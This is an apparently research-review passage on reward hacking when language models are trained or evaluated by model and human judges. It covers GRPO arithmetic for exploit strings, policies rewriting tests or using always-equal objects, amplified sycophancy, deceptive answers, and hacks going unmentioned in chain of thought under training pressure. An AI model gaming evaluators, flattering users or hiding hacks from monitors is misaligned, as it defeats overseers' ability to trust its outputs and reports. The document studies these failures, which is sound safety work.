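Suppose the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers in a GRPO group and gives each accepted answer a reward of 1. The group's mean reward is q, and its standard deviation is √(8q(1 − q)/7). An accepted answer therefore has an advantage of

$$A=\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}}=\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

The advantage sets how strongly training pushes the policy toward an answer, or away from it if the value is negative.

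| Answers accepted out of eight | Advantage of each accepted answer | Advantage of each rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | 0.54 | −1.62 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 |

On a hard problem, a lone "{" may be the only accepted answer in its group, which earns it an advantage of 2.47. On an easy problem, where the judge accepts six answers, the same "{" earns 0.54. If the judge rejects it, the penalty is much larger on the easy problem.

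Lyu and colleagues used a hard set of problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and an easy set, which it had solved five to seven times. With planted patterns, exploitation appeared in 12 of 21 runs on the hard set and in none of 12 on the easy set. Some patterns on the easy set did not spread despite exposures as high as 9.4.

Smaller advantages are only part of the explanation. A pattern gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the other answers in its group. Its expected advantage is proportional to

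$$\frac{f-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 21% of all answers on hard problems and about 64% on easy ones. A pattern that the judge accepts 60% of the time therefore has a value of 0.96 on hard problems and −0.08 on easy ones, where training would slightly discourage it. Multiplying this value by the pattern's frequency gave a better predictor than exposure, with an AUROC of 0.993, mainly because it ranked the harmless patterns on easy problems lower.

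The hard and easy problems also came from different collections, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast. But the arithmetic is a clear reason to expect trouble on hard problems, where low accuracy also leaves the most room for a gap between the judge's verdicts and the truth.

### Takeovers by patterns the judge prefers

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it predicts only which pattern spreads first. In four of the six two-pattern runs, the policy first exploited the more common pattern, although the judge accepted the rarer one more often. In three of these four runs, the rarer pattern took over 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first exploitation.

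For example, the Qwen2.5-7B judge initially accepted about 21% of the policy's answers, so both "{" and "Thought process:" were well above average. Once "{" filled most of each group, the average acceptance rate approached 69%, and another "{" gained almost nothing. "Thought process:", which the judge accepted 86% of the time, still gained. The second pattern can take over only if the policy keeps writing it. In the fourth run, the policy had stopped writing the rarer pattern, and the first one stayed dominant.

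In every run where a second pattern spread, including the main and patched runs, the judge accepted the second pattern more often than the first. So it seems that how common a pattern is matters most early in training, and how readily the judge accepts it matters more later. Similarly, in the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, the starting probabilities dominate when β is large and the scores dominate when β is small.

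### The policy's habits in other experiments

A few cheating examples accidentally included in earlier training can also teach a policy to exploit a particular flaw. In Khalifa, Khan and colleagues' *Countdown-Code* (2026), models received a Countdown puzzle as a program with a test file, and they could cheat by changing either one. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 15,600 worked examples, and roughly 1.2% of them cheated, for instance by making the test always pass. Qwen2.5-7B did not learn to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, but when it was first fine-tuned on these examples, the same reinforcement learning led it to cheat on 96% of problems, almost always by rewriting the test.

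A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned to cheat without the examples used a different method: it changed the puzzle's target number. This suggests that the examples taught a particular exploit, though the models also differed in size. Llama-3.1-8B did not start cheating even after the fine-tuning, so fine-tuning a model on examples of an exploit does not always lead it to use that exploit.

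The policy's habits also matter when the judge is a model. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a judge that gave a fixed bonus for one chosen feature. The policy began to exploit a bonus for good wishes in medical answers after 68 steps, and one for self-praise in an instruction-following task after 478. In two of eight combinations it never exploited the bonus, perhaps because it rarely produced the feature.

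Features that accompanied good answers early in training tended to spread sooner. Training may reinforce such a feature along with the good answers, so that it appears more often even before the policy starts to exploit the judge's bonus for it. This pattern is based on only six runs.

A pattern's starting frequency is a poorer guide to how soon it will take over when the training settings change. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) analyzed 325 runs on coding tasks with loopholes in the tests. Policies that cheated more often at the start sometimes took longer to reach the point where half of their answers cheated. The timing also depended on the learning rate, the number of answers per problem and the order of the problems, and it varied between repeats of the same run. Reordering the same problems nearly doubled the time before cheating became dominant. These results are compatible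 with those of Lyu and colleagues, who mostly compared patterns within a run, where the settings are the same for every pattern.

### What exposure could mean for shared origin

According to the argument from shared errors, a judge related to its policy accepts the mistakes the policy makes most often, so training encounters the judge's flaws more often. The same could be true of formats, phrases and lines of argument. A policy that learned from the same data as its judge may already favor the ones the judge accepts too readily, in which case training would find them sooner.

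Lyu and colleagues did not test this inference, and their design could not have shown the effect. They planted patterns at doses unrelated to the judges' preferences, which removed any natural link between what the policy writes and what the judge accepts. The judges also varied little in how closely they were related to the policy, since the policy and at least five of the seven judges derive from Qwen models.

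Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run paired a Qwen policy with a Qwen judge, with nothing planted, but it is weak evidence for the inference. Llama-3-70B accepted "Thought process:" about as often as the Qwen judge did, so an unrelated judge would have been about as vulnerable to the phrase. A direct test would measure how often policies from several families naturally write each pattern, and whether judges are especially likely to accept the patterns that are common in their own family.

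### Whether a policy learns to predict its evaluator

In this account, a policy can find a flaw by chance, without understanding its judge. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) investigated whether a policy also learns what its judge will accept, and whether it learns this before hacking becomes common.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems with GRPO. The evaluator was an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. One of them let a program return a special object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the expected output succeeded. At each stage of training, the researchers showed the policy a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the evaluator would accept it, and which loophole, if any, it used. Two other models scored the replies.

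The policy's ability to judge correctness passed the researchers' threshold at about step 27, its ability to predict the evaluator at step 47, and its reasoning about loopholes at step 103. Sustained hacking, defined as hacking in at least 25% of answers in two consecutive checks, began at about step 164. The order depends partly on where the researchers set the thresholds, but the combined score also predicted later behavior. Among checkpoints with a hacking rate below 5%, the rate 20 steps later was 37% for those with high scores and 5% for those with low scores.

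A policy seems able to start hacking without understanding that it is doing so. In one example, the policy was already using the always-equal object at step 40, but its reasoning treated the solution as legitimate. By step 140, its reasoning acknowledged that the program did not solve the task, and it submitted the program because the tests would pass. The policy may therefore find a hack by chance, then learn about the evaluator as training rewards the hack.

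When the researchers switched to a complete set of tests, the hacking rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, but the policy's score for understanding the loopholes barely changed. After 80 steps they restored the flawed tests, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. When they instead closed two loopholes and left one open, hacking shifted to the remaining one. Exposure could also explain this shift, since the policy may already have been using that exploit occasionally.

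The researchers also tested whether these abilities contribute to hacking by removing the internal activation directions associated with them. The hacking rate fell by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy on a separate measure fell only from 61% to 59%. However, the intervention also increased ordinary failures, so its effects were not limited to hacking.

A software test gives the same verdict for the same program, which makes it easier to predict than a language model with many vague preferences. But a policy that shares its judge's weights can produce the judge's verdicts itself when given the judging prompt, so it may have less to learn. Beigi and colleagues' experiment does not address either possibility, because its evaluator was a program.

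## Do policies learn flattery, hedging and concealment?

Anyone can see that a lone "{" is not an answer, but flattery, hedging and concealment are harder to recognize because good answers contain mild versions of all three. An assistant should agree with a user who is right, add a caveat when the evidence is uncertain, and leave out details that don't matter. These habits become reward hacking when a policy earns a higher score by endorsing a false claim, staying too vague to be wrong, or hiding a fault.

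To show that a policy learned flattery, hedging or concealment from its judge, an experiment must establish that the judge overrates the behavior and that training makes it more common. It also matters whether the judge was a model or a person, since a person shares no weights with the policy.

### Flattery

Researchers usually call flattery *sycophancy*, a term that covers both undeserved praise and agreement with a user's mistaken beliefs. An influential early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), found sycophancy in five leading AI assistants across a range of writing tasks, according to *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) reports another of the study's findings, that people were more likely to prefer an answer that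 matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Preference models, which are reward models trained on people's choices between answers, sometimes scored an agreeable answer higher than a true one.

#### How much people prefer agreement

A newer and larger study suggests that the human preference for agreement is weak and often reasonable. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public collections of human comparisons. A grading model labeled each user claim as, for example, valid, invalid or contested, then rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The grader's judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority of three human raters on 92% of 299 examples.

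The table shows how often the preferred answer was more or less agreeable than the other. In the remaining comparisons, the two were equally agreeable. The last column gives the same difference for when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference | Difference on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
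| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference was for agreeing with users who were right. On valid factual claims, the difference was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that such data can still teach a reward model to favor agreement itself. That rule works fairly well on the data if most users there are right, but a policy can then exploit it by agreeing with users who are wrong.

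The datasets differ most for users who are wrong on a moral question. Chatbot Arena collects votes from the public on an open website, while Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries for a study of diverse values. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias toward agreement is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, because they may believe the mistake in the prompt. The high figure for Chatbot Arena, where people usually vote on answers to their own prompts, fits this conjecture, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

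#### How training amplifies a small bias

Shapira and colleagues worked out when a biased reward makes a policy more sycophantic. Let p be the share of the starting policy's answers that agree with a user's false belief. Let m₁ be the average of exp(score/β) over the agreeing answers and m₀ the same average over the others. From the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, the share of agreeing answers changes by

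$$p'-p=\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

Suppose the policy agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and the judge gives 0.6 to every answer that agrees and 0.5 to every answer that corrects the user. Training at β = 0.1 then raises that rate to 40%. A policy that starts at 1% rises only to 2.7%, which is why Shapira and colleagues expect little amplification in a model that is confident of its facts. But under stronger optimization, at β = 0.02, the same policy ends up agreeing 60% of the time.

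The average score can also be misleading. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0.3 and the other 10%, which are more charming, score 0.9. Agreeing answers average only 0.36, so the judge's scores seem to favor corrections. With light training (β = 1), the share of agreeing answers falls from 20% to 18%, so a short pilot run would suggest that training reduces flattery. With heavier training (β = 0.1), the share rises to 58% because the policy has learned to write the charming kind.

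Shapira and colleagues then measured the bias in public reward models. They used factual questions in which the user either suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average. Best-of-n selection made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

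A PPO-trained model in the same experiment was also more sycophantic across the full set of prompts than its counterpart without PPO, even though corrections earned a higher average reward than agreement on most prompts. One possible reason is that a few agreeable answers scored very high, as in the example above.

The theory also gives the smallest correction that would stop the amplification, which is to subtract β·ln(m₁/m₀) from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief. In the first example this is 0.1, the same as the undeserved bonus. To apply the correction, a developer needs a detector for such agreement, and Shapira and colleagues warn that a policy could exploit the detector's errors in turn. They did not test the correction in training.

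#### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of flattery in a released product came from human feedback. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

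OpenAI added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback. It later explained, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that its changes had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers felt that the updated model was slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because users responded well in A/B tests, which give different users different versions of a product. The users in these tests were the same kind of judge as the users whose clicks trained the model, and both groups liked being flattered.

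OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, so this was not a controlled experiment. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's early assessment that the changes had looked beneficial individually but may have made the model more sycophantic when combined. The case is still good evidence that rewards based on people's reactions can make a model more sycophantic. It also suggests that another reward signal can restrain sycophancy, since the main one had apparently been doing so.

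#### Rubrics written by a model

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment with a model as the judge. They started with 3,602 values that AI assistants express in conversation, such as empathy and responsiveness, and chose 20 that were likely to make a judge favor sycophantic answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote a grading rubric for each value. Its instructions did not mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics rewarded it anyway. The rubric for social harmony, for example, rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

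For each value, the researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B with a rubric that emphasized the value and another with a rubric that emphasized its opposite, each for 1,000 steps of GRPO. They then tested the copies on 3,328 messages designed to elicit undeserved agreement.

| Training step | Gap in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 points |
| 250 | 1.1 points |
| 500 | 1.7 points |
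| 1,000 | 3.0 points |

By the end of training, copies trained to emphasize a value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for copies trained on the opposite and 37.9% for one trained with a neutral judge. The gap was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at 6 points. The gap was still growing when training stopped.

This is direct evidence that a model judge's instructions can teach flattery, but the effect is small even though the researchers chose the values to produce it. With 20 values chosen at random, some gaps were positive and others negative. The experiment used only one small policy, so it is weak evidence of how much sycophancy a typical rubric causes in a large model.

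Other evidence about model judges is less systematic. The stock reassurances that Bai and colleagues saw in over-trained assistants came from training against a preference model whose harmlessness labels another model had written. Wang and colleagues list sycophancy and excessive politeness among the surface traits that policies amplify under both human and model feedback.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 finished models, whose rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%. The lowest rates show that a model can go through modern training without becoming very sycophantic, at least on this test. The prompt also affected the rate. Placing a one-paragraph description of the user before the question raised it by 7 points on average, more than twice the effect of the rubrics. The rate rose for all 14 models, though by only 0.3 points for one.

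### Hedging

A policy might also learn to protect its score by adding caveats, avoiding definite claims or refusing to answer. Whether this pays depends on how the judge treats a hedged answer compared with a direct one. Let c be the chance that the policy's direct answer is right, f the judge's false-positive rate, n its false-negative rate and h the chance that it accepts a hedged answer. Hedging earns more reward when

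$$h > c(1-n)+(1-c)f$$

Suppose the policy has an even chance of being right. A careful judge that accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones will accept a direct answer 52.5% of the time. If it accepts hedged answers 60% of the time, training against it encourages hedging. The judge at the end of Zhou's self-play on GSM8K accepted about 97% of right answers and 91% of wrong ones, so a direct answer passed about 94% of the time whether or not the policy knew the answer. Against such a judge, hedging usually loses reward. The most easily persuaded judges should therefore teach a policy to sound confident, while a stricter judge that tolerates caveats may teach it to hedge.

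Some earlier results fit the first half of this prediction. Rentschler and Roberts' policy got a "Yes" from its judge model by insisting that its answer was correct, and Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge model accepted many answers containing similar claims. Neither experiment tested hedged answers, so the results show that judges can overrate confidence but don't show whether they penalize honest uncertainty.

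The nearest measured result in the other direction comes from Eisenstein and colleagues. Their policies wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers when rewarded for factual accuracy. Leaving out a number serves the same purpose as adding a caveat, because the summary then contains fewer claims that a judge could mark as wrong. This judge was also a model, and training clearly increased this behavior.

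Liu and colleagues' gold judge gave top scores to the refusals that cited invented rules, but a refusal earns almost no points under a rubric that lists the facts an answer should contain.

#### Rubrics that vague answers can satisfy

Shan and Shao (2026) note in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that the wording and format of a rubric's criteria can change the scores, and that yes-or-no checklists are easy to add up but coarse.

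A coarse rubric item can give full credit to a vague answer. Suppose a user asks about a medicine that can damage the liver. The answer "Side effects vary, so ask your doctor about the risks" satisfies the criterion "discusses side effects", but not "states that the medicine can damage the liver and names the warning signs". If a rubric has ten equally weighted coarse items, an answer that mentions all ten in general terms scores 10, while an answer that covers only seven, but with specific and correct advice, scores 7. GRPO would then reinforce the vaguer answer. A scale with several levels could give partial credit for a vague mention, if the judge can tell the levels apart.

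Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included, so the rubrics were open to this problem. The researchers did not report whether the trained policies' answers became vaguer.

Shan and Shao describe exploiting a rubric as overfitting to one version of the criteria, which suggests training with several versions. That should help when a trick depends on the wording of a single item. It would do little against vague answers if every version rewards merely mentioning a topic, just as a panel of judges offers little protection against a flaw they all share.

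Some of the sycophancy that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured may be hedging. They count hedging as one way of implicitly agreeing with a user, and an evasive answer avoids a "contentious correction" as well as an agreeable one does. Their main results do not separate evasive answers from agreeable ones, so it is unclear how much of the three-point gap came from hedging.

There is therefore little evidence that training increases hedging. None of these experiments counted caveats or expressions of uncertainty before and after training, and none compared a judge's scores for the same answer with and without a caveat. A rise in caveats would also be hard to interpret without knowing which ones were justified. A policy that gets better at identifying questions it is likely to get wrong should hedge more on them, and a good judge should reward that.

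### Concealment

Concealment covers several behaviors that researchers measure in different ways. A policy can make a wrong answer look right, leave a shortcut out of its written reasoning, or withhold information that the user needs. None of these requires intent to deceive, because training can reinforce an answer that hides a fault even if the policy didn't plan to hide it.

#### Wrong answers that people approve

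In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that human evaluators approved more of a model's wrong answers after RLHF than before it. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, describes the change as a shift from truthful answers to persuasive but misleading ones that exploit biases in human feedback.

The result closely resembles Zhou's later finding that a frozen model judge accepted more of the policy's wrong answers after a round of self-play. In both cases the evaluators stayed the same while the answers became more convincing. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were people, so training can make errors more persuasive even when the evaluator and the policy are different kinds of system.

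#### Training pressure on written reasoning

Many current models write out their thoughts before they answer, and developers can read this text for signs of reward hacking. If training optimizes this text as well as the answers, the model may learn to stop mentioning its hacks.

An estimate of this effect comes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. Google analyzed an existing small run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of training:

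- Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A developer who looked only at the terms in the reasoning would have concluded that hacking had declined, but the solutions showed that it had increased. If hacks rose by the same 26% as the features associated with them, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common, while mentioned hacks fell by only about 10%.

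In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline, though it is only one comparison between small runs. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses cases in which Anthropic accidentally put such pressure on the chain of thought (CoT), the model's written reasoning, and warns that these cases can give a misleading picture of how a model behaves.

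Training can teach a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts if admitting a shortcut lowers its reward more than leaving it unmentioned. This can happen even if the judge doesn't favor bad answers.

#### Lie detectors in preference learning

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski et al., 2026) studies whether a lie detector can keep training from rewarding deception. The detector is a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal activations whether an answer is deceptive. The paper uses it only to decide how to label the training data, not as a reward.

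Most of their experiments use a dataset in which the model knows something that the user would want to know. In one example, an activist asks how preparations for a protest are going, and the model knows that the activist's personal data has leaked to the company the protest targets. A deceptive answer discusses the speakers and the press coverage but doesn't mention the leak.

Each training example pairs a truthful answer with a deceptive one. If the detector flags an answer, an expensive and reliable labeler scores it. Otherwise a cheap labeler does, and this labeler likes lies that the detector has missed. The researchers simulated both labelers with fixed scores of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for a truthful answer and −1 for a detected lie. The chance that the labels favor the lie is

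$$P(\text{lie preferred})=\frac{e^{R_{\text{lie}}}}{e^{R_{\text{lie}}}+e^{R_{\text{truth}}}}$$

which is 73% for an undetected lie and 12% for a detected one. With a detector that catches 60% of lies, the deceptive answer wins 36% of comparisons overall. Such labels favor honesty on average, but a reward model trained on them can still learn to score undetected lies above honest answers.

The researchers trained Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters in this way, holding the KL divergence near 0.15. GPT-4o judged whether the trained policies' answers were deceptive. With a detector set to catch 99% of lies, 34% of the smallest model's answers were deceptive and undetected, compared with 14% of the largest model's. Qwen3 models showed a similar but noisier trend. When the detector caught at least 90% of lies, the larger Llama policies produced less undetected deception than before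 reinforcement learning.

Larger policies ended up more honest partly because they started reinforcement learning more honest. In most groups of experiments, the starting policy's deception rate predicted the final rate about as well as the reward model's preference did. The trend does not mean that larger reward models were harder to exploit, since with weaker detectors they learned the cheap labeler's preference for undetected lies more thoroughly.

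The method also worked with less labeling. Instead of sending flagged answers to the reliable labeler, the researchers gave them all a low score, including truthful ones that the detector had flagged by mistake. With detectors that caught at least 90% of lies, undetected deception was again roughly 10% to 20%.

False alarms were the main practical problem. In Llama and Qwen models with more than a billion parameters, a detector trained on the same kind of data as the policy caught 90% of lies while wrongly flagging fewer than 3% of truthful answers. A detector trained on a different dataset wrongly flagged more than 30% of truthful answers from Qwen models. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a detector trained on other models' answers flagged more than half of the model's own truthful answers at the strictest settings.

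The policies also picked up verbal habits. The smallest Qwen policy began nearly every answer with "Unfortunately", followed by a phrase such as "I must inform you". Many of these answers were truthful, so the policy had apparently learned that sounding candid earns reward regardless of the content.

The researchers chose the cheap labeler's scores, so these results show how training responds to a judge that prefers undetected lies, but not whether real judges prefer them. If the cheap labeler had favored the truth, the lie detector might have made little difference.

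### Whether these habits need a shared origin

A policy can learn flattery and persuasive errors from a judge that is unrelated to it. GPT-4o's judges were users who clicked thumbs-up on its answers, and in Wen and colleagues' experiment human evaluators approved wrong answers. The rubric experiment changed the judge's instructions but kept the same policy and training method, so the judge's relation to the policy cannot explain the difference in flattery.

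Part of the blind spot probably comes from human preferences that the judge has learned. A reward model trained on human comparisons learns the raters' preference for agreement along with their better judgments. A prompted judge may have the same bias, because its developers usually trained it on human feedback too. Two judges from different companies could therefore overrate the same flattering answer even if they share no weights. Choosing an unrelated judge would not help, but collecting different comparisons might. The annotators in Community Alignment slightly preferred answers that did not go along with invalid moral claims.

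Human preferences do not explain every blind spot. Several models accept "Thought process:" as the solution to a mathematics problem, which no person would. The evidence also does not rule out an extra effect from the judge being related to the policy, because none of these studies trained the same policy to flatter or conceal against judges that differed only in how closely they were related to it. In the lie-detector experiments, the policy, the reward model and the detector all came from the same network, but the preference for undetected lies came from the simulated labeler.

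Shapira and colleagues suggest that a human rater who holds the same misconception as the user will prefer an answer that repeats it. Mahbub and Feng found the same effect when models judged answers they agreed with. A policy that learned a common misconception from human writing may repeat it often, and both human and model judges may accept it.

People also find these habits harder to catch than a meaningless string. When OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update, users' approval could not reveal the flattery, because the flattery was part of what they liked.

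## Do tests written and scored by models miss the same errors?

After training, a developer must check whether the policy improved, and models now do much of this work too. A model may write the test questions, grade the answers, or both. If it has the same blind spot as the judge used in training, the policy can pass the test with the habits that earned it undeserved reward. This happened with Liu and colleagues' policy on Arena-Hard, where its invented rules led GPT-4.1 to favor its answers.

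A test written and scored by models can miss an error because none of its questions expose it, or because the grader accepts a wrong answer. Suppose a policy corrects most users' mistakes but flatters the recently bereaved. It passes a test with no bereaved users, however good the grader is, and it passes a test full of them if the grader rewards flattery. A better grader would catch the flattery in the second test, but the first would still need bereaved users added.

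### The first large set of model-written tests

In December 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They described a behavior to a language model and had it write many short questions, each with the answer that a model showing the behavior would give. A model then scored the questions, and the researchers kept those it rated relevant and correctly labeled. Human raters checked samples and mostly approved of them. Using these tests, the researchers found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's views back to them, and that training on human preferences did not remove this sycophancy.

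*Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, a product of a 2024 research training program, compared the model-written questions with human-written ones from the same collection. Models often responded very differently to the two sets, even within one category of behavior, and the sets formed separate clusters when the researchers compared the sentences numerically. The two sets therefore measured somewhat different things under the same label, which raters reading one question at a time would not notice.

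The critique also found low-quality questions, questions that could not elicit different responses, and plain errors. Some of these problems affected the human-written questions too. The researchers used a model to grade question quality, so this part of their evidence has the weakness they were investigating.

### Benchmarks that favor their author

A model might do better on a test it wrote itself. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write benchmarks for mathematics and language understanding, then tested all seven on every benchmark. They divided each model's score by the group's average and compared this ratio with the model's ratio on a human-written benchmark. On models' own benchmarks, the ratio was higher by an average of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. With that average gain, a model that scored at the group's average on the human-written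 mathematics benchmark would score about 10% above average on its own.

The researchers then estimated three causes separately. To isolate wrong labels, they had the model write the answer key for human-written questions. To isolate wording, they had the model paraphrase human-written questions. To isolate the choice of questions, they used the model's own questions but had OpenAI's o3-mini, in place of people, reword them and write the answer key.

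| Cause of the advantage | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| wrong labels | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |

The effects add up to more than the total, so they overlap. Wrong labels have by far the largest effect. A model tends to make the same mistake when it writes the answer key and when it takes the test, so the mistake counts as correct, as it does with a blind-solving judge.

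This does not show that missing questions are a minor problem. The measure compares models with each other, so it detects when a model's choice of questions favors it over the others. If all seven models overlook a topic, none gains an advantage, and the measured bias doesn't change.

To reduce the bias, Yuan and colleagues had the models pool their lists of topics, paraphrase each other's questions and revise their labels after seeing the others' answers. They then combined the benchmarks, giving more weight to those whose results agreed with the combined ranking. The average correlation with human-written benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833. Errors that most of the models share would probably survive this procedure, because it favors agreement between models.

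*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) separated the role of writing a test from that of grading it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 wrote texts in four languages, including Bemba and Aymara, for all three models to translate into English. The table shows how many places higher, in a ranking of three, each model placed on its own test than it did on average on the other two. When the models only wrote the texts, a separate translation metric graded the translations.

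| Role of the model | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrote the texts | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| wrote the texts and graded the translations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

When a model both wrote and scored a translation test, it ranked itself first. Models had an advantage on tests they wrote, partly because some of the texts were poorly written. In Bemba and Aymara, 22% of Gemini's texts repeated the same phrases over and over, and models translated their own flawed texts better than rival models did. Selecting more varied texts reduced the advantage.

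The problem was much smaller when the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, with gains of at most 0.15 places. On general chat prompts in English and Korean, Gemini and Claude barely favored themselves. GPT-4.1, however, gained about 0.2 places in each of English, Korean and Bemba. All these figures use the other models' rankings as a stand-in for the truth, so they would not reflect any error the three models share.

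### Preference leakage

A grader can also be related to the model it grades through that model's training data. Developers often train a smaller model, the *student*, on answers written by a stronger one. If the stronger model or a related one then grades the student, it may reward habits the student copied from the stronger model. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect by having GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of a student on each set of answers, then had the same three models judge the copies against each other.

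Let w_ij be the win rate that judge j gives to student i, and let a_i be the average of w_ii and w_ij. The leakage score for a pair of teachers is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{ii}-a_i}{a_i}+\frac{w_{jj}-a_j}{a_j}\right)$$

The score is 20% if each judge gives the student it taught 60% of the wins and the other judge gives that student 40%. With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was the same with a larger Qwen student. Using one model as both teacher and judge therefore does not always produce a measurable bias. GPT-4o and Llama may favor the same qualities in answers, so both could overrate both students without affecting the score.

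The researchers used the GPT-4o and Gemini pair to vary how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data:

| Relation between judge and data writer | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| same model | 23.6% |
| data writer trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| same company, older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

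The bias shrinks as the models become less closely related, as expected if shared origins cause it. But the judges in the last row are also weaker, and a judge that votes more randomly would show less bias regardless of its origins.

The training method mattered as much. The score fell to 5.2% when the teachers only chose between pairs of answers and the student learned from those choices with DPO. Copying a model's answers therefore seems to pass on its preferences more strongly than learning from its choices does. The DPO setup is closer to training on a judge's verdicts, but the student never searched for answers the judge would overrate.

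Judges could not reliably recognize their own students' writing, so simple self-recognition does not explain the bias. Given an answer, a small classifier could tell 82% of the time which of three students had written it, so the students did carry traces of their teachers. In a repeat of the experiment with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the GPT and Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%.

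These scores measure disagreement between judges, so they don't show which judge is wrong. Li and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4 judge human-labeled comparisons involving models such as Vicuna that had learned from GPT output. Its errors favored those models over the models they were compared with by 17.8 points. Asking GPT-4 to reason first reduced this gap only to 15.6 points, while adjusting its scores using a held-out set reduced it to 7.3.

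Overlapping training data may have similar effects on models that judge image captions. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models score their own and each other's captions. After adjusting for caption quality and each judge's strictness, they found that models favored their own captions and that some related models favored each other's. They suspect that reused components and shared training examples are the cause.

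### Auditors that hold a conversation

Newer tools, such as Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, test a model in a simulated situation instead of asking it a fixed question. A researcher writes a short instruction, such as a request to test whether a model will deceive its employer, and an *auditor* model invents the details. The auditor plays the user, makes up the results of any software tools, and can go back and try another approach. A judge model then scores the transcript for deception, sycophancy and other behaviors. For the first release, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 instructions, which it said were too few to explore many unusual cases.

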